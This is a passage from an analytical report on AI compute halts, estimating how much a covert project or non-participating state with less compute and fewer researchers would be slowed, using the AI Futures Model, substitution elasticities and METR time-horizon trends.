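A halt that every major state joins can still leave compute outside if one of them cheats. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in an online discussion of Plan A, estimates that China could secretly hold 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of a deal (80 percent interval). The estimate assumes a year of Chinese preparation and competent US enforcement. The median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before accounting for the chance that inspectors later detect the project.

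The project's scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the median is about 0.75 percent of the total. The 1.5 percent in Scott Alexander's summary is about twice that, which makes it close to a worst case. The number of hidden chips also depends on the date of the deal. A deal in late 2026, with perhaps 40 to 55 million H100e in the world, would leave only 300,000 to 400,000 hidden at 0.75 percent.

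A covert project is a single project, so *m* is 1. With *L* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.7, the formula gives the following values. The last column assumes that the leader used half its compute for research and that the covert project uses all of its own.

| Hidden share of world compute | *k*, equal research fractions | *k*, all hidden compute used for research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 286 | 143 |
| 0.75% | 38 | 19 |
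| 1.4% | 20 | 10 |

Even at the top of the interval, the covert project has only a tenth of the leader's research compute. The uncertainty is still very large, since *k* is 14 times as large at the top of the interval as at the bottom.

Chip smuggling provides an imperfect check on these percentages. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China in violation of export controls through 2025, or roughly 1.5 to 8 percent of the world's stock. Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is fewer chips than the AI Futures Project's median for a covert project but a larger share of the world's stock at the time, about 3 percent compared with about 0.75 percent. However, export controls did not involve inspectors inside China, and the smuggled chips were spread among many buyers, whereas a covert project would need to keep its chips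 together and hidden for years. The comparison is a reason to try values above 1.4 percent, but it doesn't show that the AI Futures Project's interval is wrong.

### Researchers

Progress also depends on researchers, and how much they matter relative to compute affects the conversion from *k* to *N*. The estimate therefore also needs a labor ratio, which is the number of capable researchers the leader had divided by the number the strongest non-participant can use. There is much less public data on researchers than on chips, so this ratio is largely a matter of judgment.

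Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, all American, as the developers with the most compute. A halt that covers them would include many of the people with direct experience of training the largest models. Outsiders would still have expertise, since Chinese developers have built models only about half a year behind the frontier. Recorded Future, a security research company, describes China's access to AI talent as improving but still insufficient. The labor ratio is therefore probably lower than the compute ratio if China does not participate. Chinese researchers are also used to working with too few chips, as they would be during a halt.

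Some researchers could move to countries outside the halt. Frontier developers already compete hard for staff, and in 2025 Meta offered top researchers what Epoch AI calls enormous compensation packages. A halt might make researchers easier to recruit, because many would be unable to do the work they were hired for. Moving abroad is a much bigger step than changing employers in California, and governments could restrict it. But some researchers at American companies are citizens of countries that might stay outside the halt, so they would be returning home.

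If only a few researchers moved, the labor ratio would hardly change, since ten people joining a group of 500 would increase its size by 2 percent. But if those ten knew how the leader had trained its latest model, they could save the group months of experiments. That saving would appear in the catch-up time instead of in *N*.

Secrecy makes the labor ratio worse for a covert project. The project can't recruit openly, and it can only use people it trusts who are willing to stop publishing and discussing their work. It also has to weigh the value of each new researcher against the added risk of exposure. As an invented example, suppose the leader had 1,000 researchers and a cheating state has 500 of similar ability. If the state can bring only one in ten of its researchers into the project, the project has 50, and the labor ratio is 20 instead of 2. The size of a country's AI workforce is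 therefore a poor guide to the number of researchers in a secret project there.

Automation could reduce this disadvantage. If a halt begins after the Automated Coder exists and the covert project has a copy, the coder can do much of the engineering that would otherwise require people. The project would still need some researchers to choose and interpret experiments, at least until the AI could do that too. In that case the labor ratio matters less, and the project's chips have to run both its experiments and the AIs that make up most of its workforce.

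## Convert less compute into slower progress

In 2026 the AI Futures Project used a modified version of its AI Futures Model to estimate how much longer AI development takes with a tenth of the research compute. The median estimate was about 6 times as long, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8, so a *k* of 10 gives an *N* of about 6.

The calculation compares two projects that begin at the same frontier. One keeps the research compute and staff it has at the start. The other loses nine tenths of its research compute, split evenly across experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. Because both begin at the frontier and neither gets more chips, *N* excludes the time a real non-participant would need to catch up and the effect of any chips it adds later.

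### The two equations

The first equation describes capability, measured by effective compute *E*:

d*E*/d*t* = *T* × *S*

*T* is the rate at which the project spends FLOP on training, and *S* is its software efficiency at the time.

The second equation describes software:

(d*S*/d*t*) / *S* = *R* / *S*^β

The left side is the percentage growth of software efficiency. *R* is research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Once software efficiency has quadrupled, the same effort produces half the percentage growth it used to if β is 0.5, and a quarter if β is 1.

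Research effort combines the number of experiments a project can run with research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In this model, an AI system's taste depends on its capability, so two projects at the same level of *E* have equally good automated researchers. But the project with fewer chips can run fewer of these researchers and fewer experiments.

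### Why old training runs don't improve

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE multiply software efficiency by training compute. The unmodified AI Futures Model, which that paper introduced, does the same. All three therefore simplify by treating past training as if it had used today's methods.

Suppose a developer has used 10^26 FLOP for training at a software efficiency of 1, and is using another 10^26 FLOP a year. It then loses nine tenths of its compute, but its software efficiency still doubles over the next year. A modeler using the older equation can represent the loss in two ways, and both give wrong results.

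One method is to divide the accumulated training compute by ten. Effective compute then falls immediately from 10^26 to 10^25, as if the developer had to retrain its best model on the smaller budget. This overstates the slowdown, because the developer still has that model and can go on improving it.

The other approach is to keep the accumulated compute and reduce only what comes next. After a year the developer has spent 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and multiplying by the new efficiency gives 2.2 × 10^26. This approach understates the slowdown, because capability has more than doubled almost entirely as a result of the equation applying the new methods to old training runs without rerunning them.

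The modified model applies the new efficiency only to new training. If efficiency rises steadily from 1 to 2 during the year, the reduced budget adds about 1.4 × 10^25 to effective compute, which ends the year at about 1.14 × 10^26.

The modified model still treats all of AI development as a single training run that never stops. Real developers sometimes start again from scratch, for example to adopt a new architecture, which takes far longer with few chips. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks a real tenfold cut in compute would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model estimates. But some new methods improve old models, which biases the estimate toward too much slowdown. Better ways of using a finished model, such as giving it better tools, need little or no new training.

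### The immediate effect is larger than the lasting one

Capability grows at a percentage rate of *T* × *S* / *E*. A tenfold cut in *T* doesn't immediately change *S* or *E*, so progress at first slows to a tenth of its previous rate. Software efficiency also grows more slowly, because the project has fewer experiments and researchers, but its growth rate usually falls by less than a factor of ten. *S* then grows faster than *E*, so each training FLOP adds a larger percentage to *E*, and progress speeds up until capability and software grow at the same rate.

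This recovery can take years. Suppose capability and software were both growing tenfold a year, and the cut reduces software growth by a factor of 4.5. If software growth then stays constant, capability progress runs at 10 percent of its old speed on the first day, 15 percent after two years and 19 percent after four, eventually approaching 22 percent.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

Let *f* be the factor by which research effort falls when research compute falls by *k*. The derivation has three steps.

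1. Once the recovery is over, capability and software grow at the same rate, so *T* × *S* / *E* = *R* / *S*^β. Rearranging gives *S*^(1+β) = *E* × *R* / *T*.

2. Now compare the two projects at the same capability *E*. The smaller one has *R* / *f* instead of *R* and *T* / *k* instead of *T*, so its *S* is larger by a factor of (*k*/*f*)^(1/(1+β)). It has spent less on training, so it can only have reached the same capability with better software.

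3. Better software makes further improvements harder to find. The smaller project's software growth is lower by a factor of *f* because of its reduced effort, and by a further (*k*/*f*)^(β/(1+β)) because of the added difficulty. The slowdown factor is the product of the two:

*N* = *f* × (*k*/*f*)^(β/(1+β)) = *f*^(1/(1+β)) × *k*^(β/(1+β))

With *k* at 10, *f* at 4.5 and β at 0.6, the smaller project's software is about 1.65 times as efficient as the larger project's was at the same capability. That makes improvements 1.35 times as hard to find, and *N* is 4.5 × 1.35, or about 6.1.

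The formula gives sensible answers at the extremes. When β is near zero, ideas never get harder to find, and a project can make up for its smaller training budget with better software at no lasting penalty. Only the loss of research effort matters, so *N* = *f*. When β is very large, software hardly improves for anyone, and capability grows only as fast as a project can accumulate training FLOP. A project with *k* times fewer FLOP takes *k* times as long, so *N* = *k*.

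A second check does not require assuming that the recovery is over. If research effort stays constant, the two equations can be solved exactly, and a project starting from nothing reaches capability *E* after a time proportional to (*E*/*T*)^(β/(1+β)) / *R*^(1/(1+β)). Dividing *T* by *k* and *R* by *f* multiplies that time by the same *N*.

The exact solution also shows how the slowdown depends on the distance to the milestone. The table uses the same inputs as the example above, and both projects start with the same model and software.

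| Growth in effective compute needed | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
| 2x | 8.4 |
| 10x | 7.0 |
| 1,000x | 6.2 |
| No limit | 6.1 |

If a milestone is only one doubling away when the halt begins, it falls within the recovery period, when progress is closest to a tenth of its old speed. The formula therefore gives an *N* that is too low in this case.

### Where the inputs come from

The AI Futures Project used a poll of AI researchers to estimate how research effort responds to compute. The answers suggested that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. This estimate applies to research today, when people do much of the work and can respond to a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully.

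*f* would be higher during takeoff. In the model, experiment compute becomes the main bottleneck once automated coders make labor plentiful. Research effort is then almost proportional to experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65, so a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces research effort by a factor of up to 10^0.65, or about 4.5.

The table shows *N* for a tenfold cut. The row with *f* at 1 represents a project whose research needs no compute at all.

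| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| *f* = 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| *f* = 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

Economists usually report diminishing returns to research as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress at a given level of software, β is 1/*r*. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, from historical data on three subfields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. β is then between about 0.5 and 0.8. This makes *N* between 4.0 and 4.7 if *f* is 2.5, or between 5.9 and 6.4 if *f* is 4.5.

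A less optimistic view of research gives a slightly larger *N*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the elasticity of research effort to compute at about two thirds, so a tenfold cut in compute reduces effort by a factor of 4.6. Its growth rates for compute, labor and software imply an *r* of about 0.96. Together these give an *N* of about 7.

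However, data on *r* alone can't determine *N*. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling research effort may not double the speed of progress. If it raised the speed by only 40 percent, the same *r* would imply half the β and a smaller *f*, and *N* in the last example would fall from 7 to about 3.7.

### What the simulations found

Because the formula uses approximations, the AI Futures Project also simulated the modified model many times, drawing inputs from the project's own probability distributions. The approximations were fairly accurate. With every input at its median, *N* stayed between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of when in the takeoff compute was cut. When the project placed the cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median fell to about 5, because progress at that stage depends more on human researchers and less on compute.

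Most of the width of the 3.5 to 8 interval comes from uncertainty about how fast software efficiency is improving today. The other important input is the elasticity from the poll. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the interval reflects the forecasters' uncertainty more than measured variation.

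*N* is in addition to the slowdown from freezing compute, which can itself delay progress by years. In one run of the unmodified model with Kokotajlo's inputs, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, even though the developer keeps all its chips.

*N* also lengthens a takeoff but does not prevent it. Suppose automated researchers would keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips and take the leader from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in one year. At an *N* of 6, a non-participant starting from the same point would go through the same acceleration in six years.

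### Other compute ratios

If the elasticity of research effort to compute is a constant, ε, then *f* = *k*^ε. Substituting this into the formula gives a simple rule for any compute ratio:

*N* = *k*^*p*, where *p* = (ε + β) / (1 + β)

When *k* is 10, an *N* of 6 implies a *p* of 0.78, and the 80 percent interval implies a *p* between 0.54 and 0.90. When *k* is 100, the rule gives an *N* of about 36, with a range of 12 to 64. The other ratios in the table come from the earlier estimates for China and for a covert project.

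| Non-participant | *k* | *N* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 90% of its compute pooled | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2–1.4 |
| China, 50% pooled | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.8–2.5 |
| China, 15% pooled | 9.2 | 5.6 | 3.3–7.4 |
| Covert project with 0.75% of world compute | 19 | 9.9 | 5.0–14 |
| Hypothetical | 100 | 36 | 12–64 |
| Covert project with 0.1% of world compute | 143 | 48 | 15–88 |

Estimates for *k* far from 10 are extrapolations, because the AI Futures Project assumed a constant elasticity only around a tenfold cut. Researchers have some experience to help them judge what they would do with a tenth of their chips, but few could say what they would do with a hundredth. They might find that the experiments they needed no longer fit on the hardware, or that most of what they used to run was unnecessary.

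Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* extrapolates much further, in the opposite direction. It considers the danger that builds up if a deal pauses software progress while companies keep adding chips. It takes the AI Futures Project's estimate to be that the speed of progress changes about 5x for each tenfold change in compute. A hundredfold increase in compute by 2033 would then make an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration driven by AI improving AI) 25 times faster, and a further hundredfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take a couple of weeks, or as little as a day.

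Compounding the estimate four times also compounds its uncertainty. Over a 10,000-fold change in compute, 3.5x per step gives 150x and 8x per step gives about 4,100x, so a 2.3-fold difference between the single-step estimates becomes a 27-fold difference. The uncertainty also compounds, but less, in a forecast for a covert project with a *k* of 143.

Using a single *k* also means assuming that a non-participant is equally short of every kind of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute, inference compute (which runs the automated researchers), training compute and human labor as separate possible bottlenecks. The formula for *N* can allow for one such difference, because *f* depends on research and the other *k* depends only on training. For example, if a non-participant has a tenth of the leader's chips but only a thirtieth of the leader's training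 capacity because it lacks large sites, *N* rises from 6.1 to 9.2, with *f* at 4.5 and β at 0.6.

### Whether labor can replace compute

The modified model gives experiment compute almost all the weight in research effort, at least once automation is well under way. That weight is too high if researchers can replace experiments with careful thought, and a chip shortage would then slow a non-participant with many good researchers less than the model implies.

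Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a project can make up for having little of one with enough of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the whole project. At a σ of 0, the project needs them in fixed proportions. The AI Futures Model's default is about 0.87, which makes them weak complements.

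*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded to a 1 percent fall in compute's relative price by using over 1 percent more compute per employee, compute and researchers are substitutes. The paper found a σ of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

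They then tried another version, because larger models may require larger experiments. Its input is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate for σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

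| Sample or method | σ, compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The columns disagree in nearly every variation. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but changing how they calculated compute prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements. The main estimates use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

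The second column also has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant throughout the data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

Even a correct estimate of zero would leave *N* uncertain. If a non-participant cuts its experiments and its training runs by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change, so by Whitfill and Wu's definition it can run as many frontier experiments as before. Then *f* is 1, and with β at 0.6, a tenfold cut gives an *N* of only 2.4. But the non-participant may be trying to improve a frontier model that the leader trained with far more compute. If its experiments have to match the size of that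 model, it can run only a tenth as many, and *N* is 10.

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that compute is a weaker bottleneck than economists tend to assume. Davidson considers the opposite of a halt, in which compute stays fixed and labor becomes unlimited. A σ of about 0.83 would then limit the speedup in progress to a factor of about 30. A lower σ would lower that limit, but he doubts that σ is much lower. He notes that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If progress depended on experiments close to the size of those runs, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and he sees no sign that it did.

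In an online discussion of the essay, a critic went further. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labor by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, labor should by now limit progress so much that companies would gain little from more chips, yet they keep spending heavily on them. Davidson accepted this as a good argument against the simple version of the bottleneck. He thought it was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. One reply to Davidson's historical argument was that individual companies could have kept running plenty of these experiments by spending more, even while the world's supply of compute grew slowly.

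### How much the dispute changes the estimate

The next table shows what different values of σ imply for a project that loses compute but keeps all its researchers. The calculations weight labor and compute equally at the start, as Davidson does, and set β to 0.6.

| σ | *f*, *k* = 10 | *N*, *k* = 10 | *f*, *k* = 100 | *N*, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 10 | 24 |
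| 0.83 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 17 | 33 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Labor can replace experiments but not the FLOP in a training run, so a cut in compute slows progress even if researchers barely notice it in their own work. At a *k* of 10, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate gives an *N* of 3.9 and Davidson's example gives 5.3, both well inside the AI Futures Project's interval. At a *k* of 100, they give 11 and 33. Substitution therefore matters little for a large open non-participant but a lot for a small covert project.

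The table also shows that *N* = *k*^*p* overstates *N* at high ratios if labor and compute are substitutes, because each further cut in compute slows research less than the last. If they are complements, each cut slows research more than the last, so the rule understates *N* at those ratios.

Once AI systems do most of the research, substitution helps a non-participant much less. Automated researchers run on chips, so a project with a tenth of the compute has roughly a tenth of the labor as well as a tenth of the experiments. Because both inputs fall by the same factor, neither is plentiful enough to replace the other, and σ no longer matters. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, before any allowance for duplicated work, a tenfold cut in both reduces research effort tenfold. A high σ therefore helps mainly a non-participant with many human researchers, and only while those researchers still do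 much of the work.

Such a project might still change what it works on. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland expects developers with vast amounts of automated labor to shift toward research that needs less experiment compute. The model leaves this shift out, which is one reason he expects a somewhat faster takeoff than it predicts. A non-participant short of chips would have an even stronger reason to shift, and doing so would lower its *N*.

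*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing for them more directly by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and measuring how much they achieve. Until someone runs that experiment, an *N* of 4 to 6 is a reasonable central range for a tenfold cut in compute before automation, and about 6 is reasonable after it.

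A shortage of researchers requires a separate adjustment. According to the AI Futures Project's estimates, a hundredfold increase in coding labor roughly doubles research effort, and an allowance for other research staff might raise that to a factor of three. The hypothetical covert project has 50 researchers to the leader's 1,000, so the same relationship in reverse cuts its research effort by a further factor of 1.6 to 2. With β at 0.6, this raises *N* from 6 to between 8 and 9.4. If the cheating state could use all 500 of its researchers, *N* would be at most about 6.7, so secrecy would slow the project more than the country's smaller workforce would.

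## Compare the result with a model tied to compute growth

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a roughly sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute applies to a project whose compute stays fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower AI improves when its compute keeps growing, but at a lower rate. A non-participant that keeps buying or making chips is closer to this second case.

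They measure capability by time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR gives an AI agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon, which is shorter, is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, not the agent's, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

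### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has two equations. *H* is the time horizon, *S* is software efficiency, *T* is the compute used to train a model, and *X* is the compute used for experiments:

*H* = *F*(*S* × *T*)

(d*S*/d*t*) / *S* ∝ *X*^ε / *S*^β

In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. The second is close to the AI Futures Project's equation for software, and ε (the elasticity of research effort to compute) and β (how quickly improvements get harder to find) have the same meanings in both. But here research effort comes from experiment compute alone. Extra researchers, human or automated, add nothing without extra chips, so a software-only singularity can't happen in this model.

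Let *g* be the continuous growth rate of compute, meaning the natural logarithm of its yearly multiple. For fivefold yearly growth, *g* is 1.61. The main result takes three steps:

1. Suppose 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent. The horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rates of *T* and *S*.
2. Software can grow at a steady rate only if *X*^ε rises as fast as *S*^β. So software growth settles at ε/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.
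3. If training and experiment compute both grow at *g*, the horizon grows at γ × (1 + ε/β) × *g*.

If γ, ε and β are constants, halving *g* halves the horizon's growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use about 0.95 for ε/β. With these values, the horizon doubles every 5.8 months if compute grows fivefold a year. If *g* is halved, compute grows about 2.2-fold a year and the horizon doubles every 11.7 months.

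The argument for a constant γ is that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate. Given the other equations, γ must then have been constant. But staff numbers were also growing, so the same trends fit a model in which people matter more. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version with human researchers and found that halving compute growth while staff kept growing at the usual rate would cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

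### What the Llama and Qwen models show

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each includes models of several sizes built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

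One shared slope explains 90.6 percent of the variation in 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks. The line flattens at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raises the share explained to 94.9 percent.

The data cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute but come from only two model families. The Llama horizons were measured on METR's tasks, less carefully than usual, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the others from benchmark scores. They do not consider the evidence decisive. Because methods stayed the same within each family, the data bear only on the first equation and do not test the second, on which the proportional result equally depends.

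### The projection for OpenAI

Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow because larger projects take longer to build. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. OpenAI's own spending forecast, as reported by The Information, also implies a slowdown from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues used that forecast in their model, assuming that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that and that chips keep getting cheaper at their past rate.

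AI reaches one-month tasks at a 50 percent success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80 percent success rate, it reaches them seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer because the 80 percent milestone comes later on either path, so more of the remaining progress happens after growth slows. A halt that reduces outside compute growth without stopping it also delays distant milestones more than near ones.

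The delays get longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. A version of the model with diminishing returns projects a seven-year delay for one-week tasks, compared with two years in the main version. METR expected a milder effect in its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), judging that limits on compute would slow horizon growth "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

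### Whether horizons in 2026 followed the model

The slowdown the model describes had not begun in 2026, so nobody could test its main prediction. A weaker test is whether faster horizon growth came with proportionally faster compute growth, as it should under the model.

Time horizons grew faster than the model would predict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before its November update, compared with seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used. The shorter doubling time means a growth rate 1.75 times the earlier one. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to grow about 17-fold a year to explain the difference. OpenAI's computing power grew far less than that in 2025.

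Some of the speed-up may come from measurement. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it expanded its task set, though most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. The type of training also changed. In an analysis of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI found that models trained to reason step by step improve two to three times as fast as others, but developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute over the same few months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* raised the possibility that training models to act as agents gives a one-time boost, after which growth could return to a slower trend.

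More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI helping with research. If that is right, the compute-growth model leaves out the most important change of 2026, because it does not account for labor that speeds up research.

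METR called its 80 percent figure very uncertain and said that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A statement about training compute doesn't establish what happened to experiment compute, which matters just as much in the model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs.

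It is also unclear how well horizons track the work a halt is meant to slow. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

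Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of the horizon represent equal progress. He finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This undermines the assumption that γ is constant, since the same percentage increase in effective compute should lengthen the horizon more in the easier range. The difference in difficulty doesn't explain why the horizon grew so fast in 2026, because leading models had already passed the easier range by then.

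Results on real work are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. By October they also succeeded on 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours, a higher rate than they had reached in March on tasks half as long. So the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as the old trend. But Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that OpenAI's figure is growing much more slowly than METR's trend.

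The model therefore seems to underestimate how fast a project can improve when AI contributes to its research. A non-participant with good automated researchers could progress faster than its compute growth implies, and the delays estimated below would then be too long.

### A shifted path or a stretched one

Whitfill and colleagues do not apply their model to a halt, so the calculations here are an inference from it. Suppose a non-participant has *k* times less compute than the leader had, and both have been growing at the same rate. Its compute today equals the leader's some time ago, and in this model its software does too. Its whole path is the leader's path shifted later by:

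lag = ln *k* / *g*

With a *k* of 10 and fivefold yearly growth, the lag is 2.30 / 1.61, or about 1.4 years. If the leader stops, the non-participant reaches the halted frontier 1.4 years later and then continues at the leader's old pace, so every later milestone is also 1.4 years late. Even a *k* of 100 gives a lag of only 2.9 years.

The choice of *g* can affect the lag as much as a large error in *k*. Fivefold growth is Epoch AI's figure for individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total stock of compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, which would raise the lag for a *k* of 10 to 2.9 years. The 2.2-fold estimate is based on spending, so it understates growth in computing power as chips get cheaper.

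This calculation ignores diffusion. For a Chinese company with the *k* of 9.2 estimated earlier, it gives a lag of about 17 months at fivefold annual growth. That is fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months without diffusion, but the agreement only weakly supports the calculation, because 2.2-fold annual growth would give 34 months.

If outside compute grows more slowly than the leader's did, the path is both shifted and stretched. If it stops growing, progress comes only from software and gradually fades. The proportional rule gives zero growth in this case, which is correct only as a long-run limit. With β at 0.6 and fivefold growth before the freeze, progress falls to about half its old pace immediately, to a quarter after one year and to 9 percent after five.

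The table uses the same inputs and a *k* of 10. The last column shows how long the non-participant, after catching up, would take to make the progress the leader would have made in a year.

| Yearly growth in outside compute | Years to reach the halted frontier | Years for the leader's next year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Twofold | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| None | 15 | 90 |

The bottom row is far too pessimistic to use as a forecast. The model assumes that a project with frozen compute uses the same amount of training for every new AI model, so better software has to make up the whole shortfall. A real project could train for longer or build on an existing AI model. The AI Futures Project's modified equations allow both. With the same inputs, they give about 13 years instead of 90 for a project that starts with a copy of the halted model and its methods. They are the better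 choice when outside compute is frozen.

Growth in human labor would also keep progress from falling to zero. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, if a project's compute is frozen but its staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did, progress eventually settles at about an eighth of its old pace.

In both sets of equations, a compute shortage causes a much longer delay if it is permanent. A partial halt therefore produces a fixed lag if outside compute keeps growing, but a lasting slowdown if it doesn't. The effect of an error in *k* also depends on this growth. If outside compute grows fivefold a year, doubling *k* delays every milestone by about five more months. If outside compute is frozen, doubling *k* raises the slowdown factor by about 70 percent, and the extra delay is longer for more distant milestones.

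## Estimate how soon non-participants reach the halted frontier

The lags calculated from compute growth leave out diffusion. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes it by modeling a follower that does its own research and also copies the leader. The model's main output is *C*, the catch-up time in the delay formula.

### Why catching up takes longer than the raw lead

In the simplest version of the model, *G* is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. Once the leader has halted, the gap shrinks at this rate:

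d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

The catch-up time follows in three steps.

1. Let *G*₀ be the gap on the day of the halt, and let *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*. This ratio compares diffusion with the follower's own research on that day. If *u* is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much.
2. Solving the equation gives *G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.
3. The follower draws level when *G* is zero, which happens when e^(δ*t*) = 1 + *u*. Taking logarithms:

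catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

The raw lead depends on the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, it was covering *a* + δ*G*₀ each month, so it was *G*₀ / (*a* + δ*G*₀) months behind. Dividing one by the other gives:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

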